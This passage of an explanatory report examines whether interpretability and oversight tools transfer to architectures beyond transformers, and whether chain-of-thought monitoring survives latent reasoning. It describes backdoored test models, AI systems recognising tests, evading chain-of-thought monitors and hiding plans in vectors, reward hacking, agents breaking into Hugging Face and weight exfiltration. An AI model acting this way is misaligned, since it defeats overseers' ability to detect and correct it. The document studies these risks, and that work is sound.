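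Recurrent models also have a fixed-size memory that researchers can steer. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference from this memory and added it once, just before the model's answer. A vector made from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" got RWKV to tell a story about a dog in French. Steering the memory and the activations together had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects.

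#### A lens for unfinished predictions

A tuned lens turns a middle layer's activations, h, into a provisional prediction of the next token. It computes Ah + b and applies the model's normal output step to the result. Researchers fit the matrix A and the vector b separately for each layer, to bring the provisional prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these provisional predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

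This worked because each layer in these models adds its output to a vector that runs through the whole network, and the lens uses that vector, not attention. In Mamba's early layers, however, the lens mostly returned the word the model had just read. Mamba uses the same table of vectors to represent tokens when it reads and when it writes. Minor design choices like this, which have nothing to do with recurrence, can affect how well a tool works as much as the difference between architectures does.

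#### Finding what a model knows but doesn't say

In the experiment closest to an alignment problem, Paulo and colleagues trained eleven versions of Mamba, each to answer one kind of question correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice but make systematic errors if it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on the models' activations during easy questions that mentioned Alice, and checked whether the probes could identify the right answers to hard questions that mentioned Bob.

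Given one true and one false example, the best probing method ranked the true one higher 78% of the time in Mamba and 75% in BTLM, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied a great deal by subject. In Mamba, the method reached 98% on whether a text was positive or negative but did no better than guessing on squaring numbers, even though the model often answered these correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice. A separate detector, which looked for unusual activity when the prompt mentioned Bob, worked slightly worse in Mamba than in the transformer.

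So a method for finding concealed knowledge can work in a model without attention. This is strong evidence that the method doesn't depend on attention, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a capable system that had learned to deceive on its own, without a convenient trigger such as the name Bob.

### Do different designs learn the same features?

A tool can run on a new model and still find nothing that researchers recognize. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) therefore compared what a small transformer (160 million parameters) and a small Mamba model (130 million) had learned from the same collection of text.

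The main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates activations x as a sum of learned features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and each fᵢ is the strength of one feature on the current token. Training penalizes the total strength as well as the error, so most features are at zero most of the time. One might be active only on digits, another only on a certain suffix. Wang and colleagues used 24,576 features per layer. They ran Pythia, the transformer, and Mamba on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it.

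With so many candidates, some would match by luck, so Wang and colleagues made two comparisons within Pythia as well.

| What they compared with the original Pythia features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second autoencoder on the same model | 0.81 |
| A second Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Replacing the transformer with Mamba lowered the correlation by only 0.02 more than retraining the transformer did. The true difference may be a little larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so had twice as many features to match. Wang and colleagues found similar results with RWKV. When they compared individual neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity between the two models, so researchers would have to redo any method that relies on particular neurons.

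The features that matched best were the simplest, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the matched features responded to different examples of the same theme. A feature for misleading someone would surely be complex, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of feature that matters most to alignment researchers. Wang and colleagues add that autoencoders find only some of a model's features, and that the rare ones they miss could differ more between models.

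#### The same algorithm, one step late

The two models also solved a simple problem in much the same way. A language model that has read "bay 14" will often predict "14" when it reaches the word "bay" again. In a transformer, one attention head records at "14" that the previous word was "bay". When "bay" appears again, a head in a later layer finds that record and copies "14".

Mamba has no attention heads, so Wang and colleagues replaced parts of its activity with activity from a slightly different text to find out which parts affected the answer. They found that a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, combines "bay" and "14". Layer 17 then stores the pair in its memory, and the model retrieves it when "bay" appears again.

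Mamba stores the pair one token late, at whatever follows "14", and Wang and colleagues don't know why. A researcher who knew only the transformer version would look in the wrong place, even though the algorithm is the same.

#### What newer work adds

More recent studies have adapted the tools further, but mostly to improve capabilities. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* that many interpretability methods for transformers rely on neurons and attention heads that Mamba lacks. They used Mamba's equations to calculate how strongly each earlier token influences each later one, and based their analysis on these influences instead of attention.

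Researchers found a bottleneck at the 20th layer of a small Mamba model. Multiplying selected activations by 2 or 5 at such bottlenecks improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without adjustment for individual tasks. This shows that simple interventions can have useful effects in models without attention, though not that the same interventions would make a model more honest.

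Mohan and colleagues also found a possible difference in how models store facts. Disrupting selected activations made Mamba worse at all nine types of fact they tested, such as capitals and record labels, while a similar disruption made GPT-2 worse at only two. They infer that Mamba keeps its knowledge in relatively few, overlapping places. That is hard to reconcile with their selection method, which classed 668 of the model's 768 candidates as sensitive. Disrupting that much of a layer would probably impair almost anything the model does.

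A few of the numbers inside a transformer are often thousands of times larger than the rest, usually at the first token, and they stay large through most of the middle layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that in the hybrids companies use, these numbers instead rise sharply just before each full-attention layer and then fall. The pattern was the same in 12 public models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear.

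Hybrids with more full-attention layers resemble transformers more closely in this respect. In one group of 1.3-billion-parameter models, the large values kept 18% of their size between peaks when one layer in 12 used full attention, and 78% when one in three did.

In six small hybrids, Su and colleagues set just four of these numbers to zero before each full-attention layer. Average accuracy fell from 51.6% to 29.4% on ten tasks, and from 36.9% to 4.3% on one test of finding information in a long text. Setting four randomly chosen numbers to zero instead made little difference in the models where they tried it.

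Although this wasn't an alignment study, it suggests that a steering vector or probe that works in most of a transformer's middle layers could behave quite differently in a hybrid, depending on whether it is applied just before or just after an attention layer. Researchers can correct for this difference only if they know to check for it.

### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

Mamba and Pythia learned from the same text, so it isn't surprising that they learned similar features. A successor might learn from video or from its own actions. Interpretability would carry over much better if such a system still developed mostly the same concepts as a language model.

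In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on similar representations as they become more capable, because they are all modelling the same world. Similar here means that the pattern of distances between concepts is similar. Two networks could represent "dog", "wolf" and "teapot" with completely different numbers, and both could still place "dog" closer to "wolf" than to "teapot".

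#### Translating without a dictionary

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger version of the idea on text encoders, networks that turn a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. They collected embeddings of a million passages from one encoder and of a million different passages from another. They then trained a translator, vec2vec, to convert one encoder's embeddings into the other's, without giving it any pairs of passages matched by meaning.

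Training the translator imposed several requirements. A second network, which tried to tell translated embeddings from real ones, had to fail. Passages had to stay about as similar to each other after translation as before. And if F translates from the first encoder to the second and G translates back, a round trip had to end near where it began, which means keeping

‖G(F(x)) − x‖²

small for each embedding x. In the pair of encoders that Jha and colleagues examined most closely, dropping the requirement about round trips or the one about similarity reduced the rate of correct matches from 91% to zero.

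A translation succeeded if its closest match among the second encoder's real embeddings of 8,192 passages was the embedding of the same passage. Random guessing would succeed about 0.01% of the time.

| Translation | Correct passage closest |
|---|---|
| Between text encoders from different families, on questions and Wikipedia passages | 82–100% |
| Between the same encoders, on medical records | 1–60% |
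| From a text encoder to CLIP, which learned from images and captions | 0–35% |
| From CLIP to a text encoder | 0–72% |

The first row is remarkable because the training included no information about which passages corresponded. It supports the view that encoders trained on text arrange meanings in similar ways. But all the encoders are transformers, and Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same training objective and type of data. The results on medical records show that a translation learned from one kind of text can fail on another.

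The results with CLIP are more relevant to a successor to language models, but they are much weaker. They also come from an easy case, because CLIP learned from captions as well as images, and the test used only text. None of these experiments used a network trained without language.

#### Evidence against convergence

A network's representations seem to depend heavily on its training task. The Othello networks tended not to distinguish between boards with the same legal moves, and the orbit network didn't learn Newton's law. A JEPA is designed to leave out details it can't predict.

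Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that these were small networks with narrow tasks, and that a more capable system would have to represent more of the world. That is a reasonable prediction, but nobody has built such a system. Shared data could also explain much of the similarity found so far. Language models all learn from what people have written, so they may have converged on human descriptions of the world rather than on the world itself. A better test would be whether a successor that learned without text developed similar representations.

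Even if a system's concepts matched human concepts completely, researchers still wouldn't know its goals. Two robots could represent an injured person identically, though one had learned to help the person and the other to step around them. A translator could show that a robot had detected the person, but to predict what it would do next, researchers would also have to know how that concept affects its choice of actions. In Steven Byrnes's proposed design, they would have to examine the value function as well as the world model.

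#### From activations to English

Researchers have started to build language models, sometimes called activation oracles, that answer questions about another model's activations. One approach to an unfamiliar system would be to translate its activations into those of a language model and then use an existing oracle. This would require the kind of convergence that Jha and colleagues found only between text encoders.

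A language model can learn to describe what a system without language detects, and paired examples make this much easier. Meta's researchers connected V-JEPA 2's encoder, which had learned from video without any text, to a language model, and trained the two together on videos paired with descriptions, questions and answers. The combined model could then answer questions about new videos.

A description of the system's plans would be more useful for alignment and harder to get. People can't label an intermediate goal the way they label a video, because the goal exists only in the system's numbers and they can't watch it. They could start with simple plans whose results they can observe, and hope that the translator also works on plans they can't check. Paulo and colleagues tested the same jump from easy to hard questions with Alice and Bob, and the probes succeeded in some subjects and failed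 in others.

### When a test runs but no longer predicts behaviour

The most serious objection to direct transfer is that a method may run on a new system but give misleading results. For example, a questionnaire about flattery may predict how a language model treats its users, partly because the way people write is correlated with the way they act, and the model has learned both from human text. A system that learned to act before it learned to talk might give the same answers even if they had no connection to how it acts.

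This can happen even within one architecture, as it did with the models that predicted taxi routes in Manhattan. The model trained on shortest routes and the one trained on random walks did equally well in an ordinary test, but only the second could cope with frequent detours. The ordinary test didn't reveal this difference because it included no detours.

Suppose that one system in ten is dishonest, and that a test catches 90% of dishonest language models while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. A language model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dishonest. If the test catches only 20% of dishonest systems of a new kind, with the same rate of false alarms, a system that passes still has almost a 9% chance of being dishonest. Testers would learn very little from that pass, because the chance was 10% before the test.

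To measure how many dishonest systems a test catches, researchers need some systems that they know to be dishonest. That is why they deliberately train flaws into some systems, and why repeating those experiments on a new system matters more than running the old tests on it. But a flaw that researchers added in an afternoon may be easier to detect than one that developed during months of reinforcement learning. This is already a problem with language models, and it could be better or worse in a successor. A capable system might also recognize that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over.

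The steering experiments have the same gap. Paulo and colleagues measured whether steering made a model more likely to choose the answer that expressed, for instance, a wish to survive. They didn't check whether a model that chose the other answer would act differently when someone tried to shut it down.

Developers could reduce this uncertainty by comparing test results with each new system's later behavior, starting with small early versions. They would need to do this well before the system became powerful, because a test that has made no wrong predictions may not yet have been used in a situation where it could fail.

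The table below separates three changes. In the first, another mechanism replaces attention but the model still learns from text. In the second, a general system learns mainly from something other than text but picks up language later. In the third, the system doesn't use language at all. "Shown" means that at least one experiment has worked, often in a small model. "Argued" means that there is good reason to expect success but no direct test, and "unknown" means that there is neither. The last column has more experiments than the middle one because simple agents without language are easy to build, while general systems that learn language late hardly exist yet. Two of its entries come from models of Othello. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders on these models, and in 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues changed a model's moves by editing the board position in its activations.

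| Method | Attention replaced | Text pretraining replaced | Language absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running behavioural tests | Shown | Argued | Shown in games |
| Using those tests to predict other behaviour | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training on human preferences | Shown | Argued | Shown in simulated robots |
| Training on written principles | Argued | Argued | Argued, with a language model as judge |
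| Studying trained-in flaws | Shown | Argued | Shown in games |
| Sparse decomposition of activations | Shown | Argued | Shown in Othello |
| Steering | Shown, often with small effects | Unknown | Shown in Othello |
| Translating activations into English | Shown for predictions of the next token | Argued | Shown for the content of videos, unknown for plans |

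## What would be lost if models stopped reasoning in readable text?

A model could stop writing out its reasoning and do more of its thinking in activations. It could still be a language model in every other respect, with the same training data, attention layers and ability to hold a conversation. OpenAI took a small step in this direction in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time.

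Developers who read a model's chain of thought can sometimes find out what it plans to do before it acts. Behavioural tests can't offer this, because they only show what a model did in situations that somebody thought to test.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer with 100 layers can take about 100 steps in a row before it produces a token, because each layer can build on the results of the layers below it. It can do many calculations at once within a layer, but a calculation that depends on another one's result has to happen in a later layer.

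Attention lets later tokens use earlier results, but only in higher layers. A result from layer 80 at one token can reach layer 81 at the next token, but not layer 1. To use the result in layer 1, the model has to write it as a token and read it back in. On a task that needs 1,000 sequential steps, this model would therefore have to write at least nine tokens along the way. Hybrids have much the same limit, because a Mamba layer's memory also carries information forward only within that layer.

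In their position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations see this limit as an opportunity for safety. They explain that the limit guarantees only that a model writes something on hard tasks. People can usually understand what it writes because pretraining on human text gives it a strong tendency to use words in the normal way.

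On easier tasks a model may reason in text out of habit, but it could also do the work silently, so monitoring is most dependable against harms that take long planning. Korbak and colleagues think these include many of the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying its weights to an outside computer, though they say the question is still open.

### What a monitor can do with it

A monitor is usually another language model that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or ask a person to check. When models have exploited a flaw in their training rewards, their chain of thought has often made this explicit, with phrases like "Let's hack".

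Written reasoning also helps explain failures afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* notes that much of what people know about the attack comes from what the agents wrote while planning it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, concludes that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and clears 95% of good ones scores 0.76, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no good cases.

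Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that if training rewards only the outcome of a model's reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad idea in its chain of thought. He says OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself. A model that lost reward for writing "Let's hack" might learn to leave out the phrase and still carry out the plan. OpenAI also hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the text presentable.

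### Reasoning in vectors

At the end of each pass, an ordinary model turns its final vector h into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, and looks up that token's vector as its next input. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, which skips the token during reasoning and uses

next input = h.

The model can repeat this for several steps before it returns to ordinary text. A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a token commits the model to one. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) credits Coconut with branching reasoning and better planning.

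Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, instead repeat some of their layers before producing each token. Huginn, from Jonas Geiping and colleagues in 2025, works this way, and its users can choose how many times to repeat the block. If a model has a layers before the block, b layers in it and c layers after it, k passes through the block give a depth of

a + k·b + c.

"Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times. Its depth is 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 8 layers, though it stores weights for only four.

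Coconut's method is harder to train than a looped block. Pretraining with it would lose the transformer's parallelism, because each position needs the final vector from the one before, as in an LSTM. A looped block keeps most of the parallelism because it repeats its computation within each position.

| Design | What returns to earlier layers | Readable record | Parallel pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
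| Written chain of thought | One token per pass | Yes | Yes |
| Looped block | A vector, a set number of times per token | Yes, but with more unseen work between tokens | Yes |
| Coconut | A vector, for as many steps as the developer allows | None during the latent steps | No |

According to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, Huginn did substantially better on reasoning tasks when given more passes, and a later looped model, Ouro, made gains comparable to those from written reasoning. Both are research models, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

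The most capable example so far is Astra. Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (2026) reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of the model. Astra still writes a chain of thought on hard problems, and so does Thinking Machines' looped Inkling 2 Mini, which wrote more text than a rival model with the same score.

### Seventeen bits or 65,536

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

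log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits,

or about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, as much as nearly 4,000 tokens. By this measure, a 1,000-token chain of thought returns at most about 2 kilobytes to the model's first layer, while 1,000 latent vectors have room for about 8 megabytes.

A latent vector takes up about 4,000 times as many bits as are needed to specify a token, but that doesn't make latent reasoning 4,000 times as informative. When a model reads an ordinary token, it converts the token into 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits of memory but carry at most 17 bits of information, because there are only 100,000 possible vectors. A latent vector can take many more values, but most of the differences between them may have no effect on what the network does next. Training also has to teach the later passes to use what the earlier ones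 produce.

A latent vector also contains no new facts, since the model calculates it from text it has already read. Returning the vector to the first layer saves the model from recomputing it. Attention already lets later tokens read earlier vectors in higher layers, so the 17-bit limit applies only to what returns to the first layer.

The vector's unused capacity hardly matters for oversight, however, because a plan that takes 50 tokens to write contains at most 830 bits, which would fit in little more than 1% of the vector. A person could read those 50 tokens in a few seconds. To find the same plan in the vector, researchers would have to read activations directly, which is much less reliable.

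### How much does the text leave out?

Losing the chain of thought would matter less if it had little to do with how models make decisions. The best evidence that it affects those decisions comes from experiments that edit it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. The model took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from its reasoning, and fewer when they added such remarks.

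But the text can leave out important thoughts. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic checked whether the model recognized when it was being tested, using a tool that translates activations into English. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons. It didn't write that the scenario might be artificial, but the translated activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

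In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool found such recognition more than 5% of the time, while in most of them the model almost never mentioned it in writing. The translations could be wrong, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a clean chain of thought is weak evidence that a model did no other reasoning, especially on tasks it could do without writing its reasoning out.

Until recently, models seemed unable to control their reasoning deliberately. In a March 2026 study, researchers gave more than 13 models instructions about how to reason, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the chain of thought. Most models followed the instructions less than 10% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. In one case, GPT-5.2 acknowledged using a forbidden word by writing "Oops", then used it four more times.

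### What changed with Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. The system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

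March's reassuring result about models' control over their reasoning was out of date within six months. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-5.5 succeeded only 1.7% of the time when told to modify reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 16.1% of the time and Astra 60.9%.

OpenAI also found that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. This would be stronger evidence if the two models were equally easy to monitor. If the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, Astra could have received fewer partly because its chain of thought revealed less.

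#### Were the loops responsible?

Pachocki said in September that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (reported in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Depth is the right thing to compare because 200 ordinary layers allow as much unwritten reasoning in a row as 100 layers that run twice. For a task with 1,000 steps, doubling the depth from 100 to 200 would cut the minimum number of written results from nine to four. That would make monitoring harder but still leave something to read. Outsiders can't check Pachocki's claim because OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4.

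In an independent test cited by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable succeeded 10% of the time, Astra would succeed about 49% of the time. A modest increase in depth can therefore coincide with a large increase in what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gives three other reasons why monitoring is becoming more difficult. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them more capable even when they don't write out their reasoning. He had also said that monitoring might become more difficult for reasons unrelated to architecture.

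Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, included architecture among the causes. They found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does lower perplexity (less uncertainty about the next token). They also found that reinforcement learning (RL) and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The March study had found that one kind of RL reduced this control more than tenfold, so RL's effect probably depends on how developers use it.

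These findings make it likely that the loops contributed to Astra's decrease in monitorability, but they don't show how much. They also suggest that ordinary scaling would reduce monitorability even if every company gave up looping, because better pretraining lets a model do more within the same number of layers.

### Will developers go further?

Developers have strong commercial reasons to try unwritten reasoning. Understanding AI explains that a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason almost as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory. Kahn mentions studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Looping alone can't save that much, since each extra pass takes as much computation as running the same number of new layers. The savings must come from using a smaller model or writing fewer tokens. It's also harder for competitors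 to copy a model's reasoning by training on its outputs if the reasoning isn't written down.

Reasoning in text can require more computation. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes less. The small model is easier to monitor, but its extra computation becomes expensive over millions of requests.

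Replacing the chain of thought entirely would be much harder than adding a few loops. The internet is full of people working through problems in words, as Astral Codex Ten points out, but it contains no examples of reasoning in a model's vectors. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* notes that the usual reinforcement learning (RL) methods haven't substantially improved models that reason in vectors either. One reason may be that RL relies on comparing different attempts at the same problem. Attempts in text differ because the model picks tokens partly at random, but a model that passes its vectors along unchanged would reason identically every time unless developers added randomness.

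More loops also use computation that the model could use to write more tokens. With a fixed amount of computation, the best design may be a few loops and a long chain of thought, in which case companies would keep the text for performance, regardless of its value for safety.

Readable reasoning also helps developers debug models. It can reveal that a model memorized a test's answers or failed because of a bug in the testing software. Without it, developers would have a harder time finding out why an agent went wrong after hours of work. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring, which gives companies a practical reason, as well as an ethical one, to keep reasoning readable.

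Developers' commitments are less dependable. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI published such results for Astra and released it anyway. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the position paper's first authors, later worked at OpenAI, which dismissed them and a third safety researcher around the start of October. The three wrote in a joint letter that companies relying on monitorability shouldn't make changes that reduce it further. They think their efforts to protect it led to their dismissal. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

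More models with a few loops seem likely, because the method works and at least two companies already use it. A leading model that reasons entirely in vectors seems much less likely soon, unless somebody solves the training problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, worries that other companies will go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and he has asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. A ban on looping wouldn't prevent the loss of monitorability that comes from better pretraining. A minimum monitorability score would cover both causes, but companies would first have to agree on how to measure it.

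## Would a successor be harder to align than a language model?

A language model that reasoned entirely in vectors nobody could read would still have learned most of what it knows from human writing. A system that learned only from reward would lack that background, and some researchers think this would make it far more dangerous than the language model.

### The head start from human text

A language model learns from many descriptions of promises, accidents, apologies and careless work before it receives any reward. It can recognize that a cleaner who hides dirty plates in the oven hasn't tidied the kitchen. Developers can therefore describe what they want in words, and later training mostly has to get the model to act on concepts it has already learned.

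Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research thinks the training text also supplies something like values. He told Transformer that models trained on a huge sample of human thought start out "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless". He thinks we may have "dodged a bullet" because companies first commercialized these models rather than blank systems that maximize a goal. He adds that AI based more closely on neuroscience could be "pretty dangerous".

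OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic example of reward without this head start, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning (RL). The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent that learned to collect points would also learn to finish the race. As the Manhattan Institute recounts, the agent instead found a lagoon with three targets and circled there endlessly, catching fire and crashing into other boats while its score rose.

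DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as a mistake in reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal. Suppose finishing the race is worth 100 points and each lap of the lagoon is worth 3. An agent that can keep going for more than 33 laps then does better by never finishing. Shaping is safe if designers give every situation s a number Φ(s), such as the boat's distance along the course, and pay the agent

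Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′ (leaving aside any discount on later rewards). A boat that goes in a circle ends where it began, so its extra rewards add up to zero.

The repair works because everyone knows the goal is the finish line. Nobody can write down a similar Φ for running a hospital. A language model encodes at least a rough description of what running a hospital well would mean, so its developers don't have to put all of it into a formula.

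But an AI can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. *Success without dignity* suggests that pretraining could give an AI both the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for and the concept of fooling the supervisor into thinking it did well. It also suggests that basic checks could make such deception hard to carry out. Still, human text describes both honest workers and skilled frauds, and later training determines which of them the model acts like.

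### Byrnes's case for danger

Steven Byrnes, who expects a brain-like successor to language models, agrees that today's models are mostly nice. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that this is almost no evidence of how artificial superintelligence (ASI) would behave. He reasons that an AI competent enough to build a large company couldn't have chosen the right actions by luck. He thinks that in practice it must either imitate people who know what to do or choose actions for the results it expects, which he calls consequentialism.

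Pretraining is an unusually direct kind of imitation, because a model's prediction of the next word is also what it writes. *Foom & Doom 2*, the second part of Byrnes's 2025 series, points out that the brain can't imitate this way, because predicting what someone will say is a different task from moving one's own mouth. People imitate when they want to, so someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does. A pretrained model copies without any such desire. People who act kindly in its training text usually aren't hiding a murderous plan, so a model that copies their kindness usually isn't hiding one either.

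Byrnes estimates how much imitation contributes with some made-up probabilities for a hard mathematical proof. A network with random weights would produce a correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback raises it to 1%, and RL on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Pretraining therefore doubles the probability

log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156

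times, and everything afterwards doubles it only log₂(0.3 / 10⁻³) ≈ 8 times. On these numbers, about 95% of the doublings come from imitation.

A brain-like RL agent would get none of its behaviour this way. Byrnes asks readers to imagine someone with no social instincts who sees a man queue and get an ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but this creates no desire to queue unless they already want ice cream. Understanding the man's feelings doesn't change that, just as hunters can work out what an animal wants and use that knowledge to kill it.

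#### What reward would teach

The agent's desires would have to come from its reward function, and Byrnes expects an ordinary reward function to produce the wrong ones. A reward function is computer code, so it can reward only what code can measure. One game-playing program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. Similarly, a penalty for lying applies only to lies that are detected, so it may teach the agent to avoid getting caught. An agent rewarded when a person is happy might eventually find that drugging the person works best.

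An obvious answer is to learn the reward from human judgements, as developers do for chatbots. Byrnes replies that this works for chatbots because they start with sensible behaviour and RL changes it only a little. Developers often maximize

average score − β·KL(new model ‖ old model),

where the KL term measures how far the new model's outputs have moved from the old one's, and β sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, a chatbot can find flaws in the scoring and start producing high-scoring nonsense, such as the same word over and over.

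RL would have to build all of a brain-like agent's behaviour. The agent would have no competent earlier version to stay close to, so a strong penalty for changing its behaviour would leave it incompetent. And if it learned well enough to run a company, it could exploit a flaw in the scoring with a workable plan instead of gibberish.

Its aims could also shift after release, because it would never stop learning. *My AGI Threat Model*, by Byrnes, imagines an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, concludes that everything is conscious, and no longer values people's lives above those of ants. No test on release day could have caught this, since the AGI didn't yet have the idea.

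### People are consequentialists too

Human brains use planning and reward, and people pursue goals for years, yet most of them still care about their friends. This is evidence that planning and reward don't have to produce a sociopath. Byrnes accepts this and builds his research on it. He thinks people have innate rewards that make kindness and fitting in feel good, and guesses that those rewards would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code to write, though nobody knows what that code is.

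Byrnes is also less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone. Evolution could shape human desires only indirectly, by selecting innate drives that then influenced what people learned to want, but AI developers will be able to write the drives themselves. Byrnes is therefore describing an unsolved engineering problem, and he predicts ruthless AI only if developers build powerful agents before anyone solves it. He thinks they probably will, and has put the chance of doom at around 90%.

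The game agents he cites show that reward doesn't produce kindness by itself. But a boat-racing agent learned only from points, so its behaviour is poor evidence about an agent that first learned how people act and then pursued goals.

A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggests that a model that can imitate people deeply enough might also imitate how they invent things, including the restraint that usually goes with it. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. To develop new sciences, the models would need some way of deciding which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right to them, their errors would accumulate. If they kept whatever worked, selection by results would gradually replace what they had learned from people.

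Small changes could add up to a large one. If every round of learning replaced 1% of a model's original inclinations, 37% would remain after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. But this assumes that selection removes a model's kindness as readily as its mistaken beliefs. Human scientists have selected theories by their results for centuries without becoming ruthless, because their social instincts didn't depend on the theories. Developers might likewise select a model's beliefs by their results while using separate training to maintain how it treats people. Nobody has shown that this would work for even one year of learning.

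### Would a successor do without human data?

A successor may need human data just to become capable. Even AlphaStar began by learning from human matches, and StarCraft is far simpler than office work, where an agent would have to understand contracts, jokes and half-finished instructions.

How much this helps depends on what the data is used to train. An agent that learns to act by copying people gets the head start that Marblestone describes. An agent that uses the same recordings only to train its world model learns to predict people, which is also useful for deceiving them. V-JEPA 2's video training was of this second kind. It taught the model what tends to happen next without giving it any preference among outcomes.

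Good predictions of people could still make alignment easier. Developers can try to connect the reward to a concept of injury only if the world model contains one. Byrnes mentions a reward function that assigns value to whichever concepts a spoken command activates in the world model. He lists it among the reasonable-sounding ideas that researchers will try without knowing whether they are safe.

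#### Writing the objective down

Yann LeCun expects a system built around a world model to be safer than a language model, because its designers could give it explicit objectives. He calls this objective-driven AI. In his 2022 proposal, the system predicts the situation s that would follow from a possible action and computes its total cost,

C(s) = u₁I₁(s) + u₂I₂(s) + … + v₁T₁(s) + v₂T₂(s) + …

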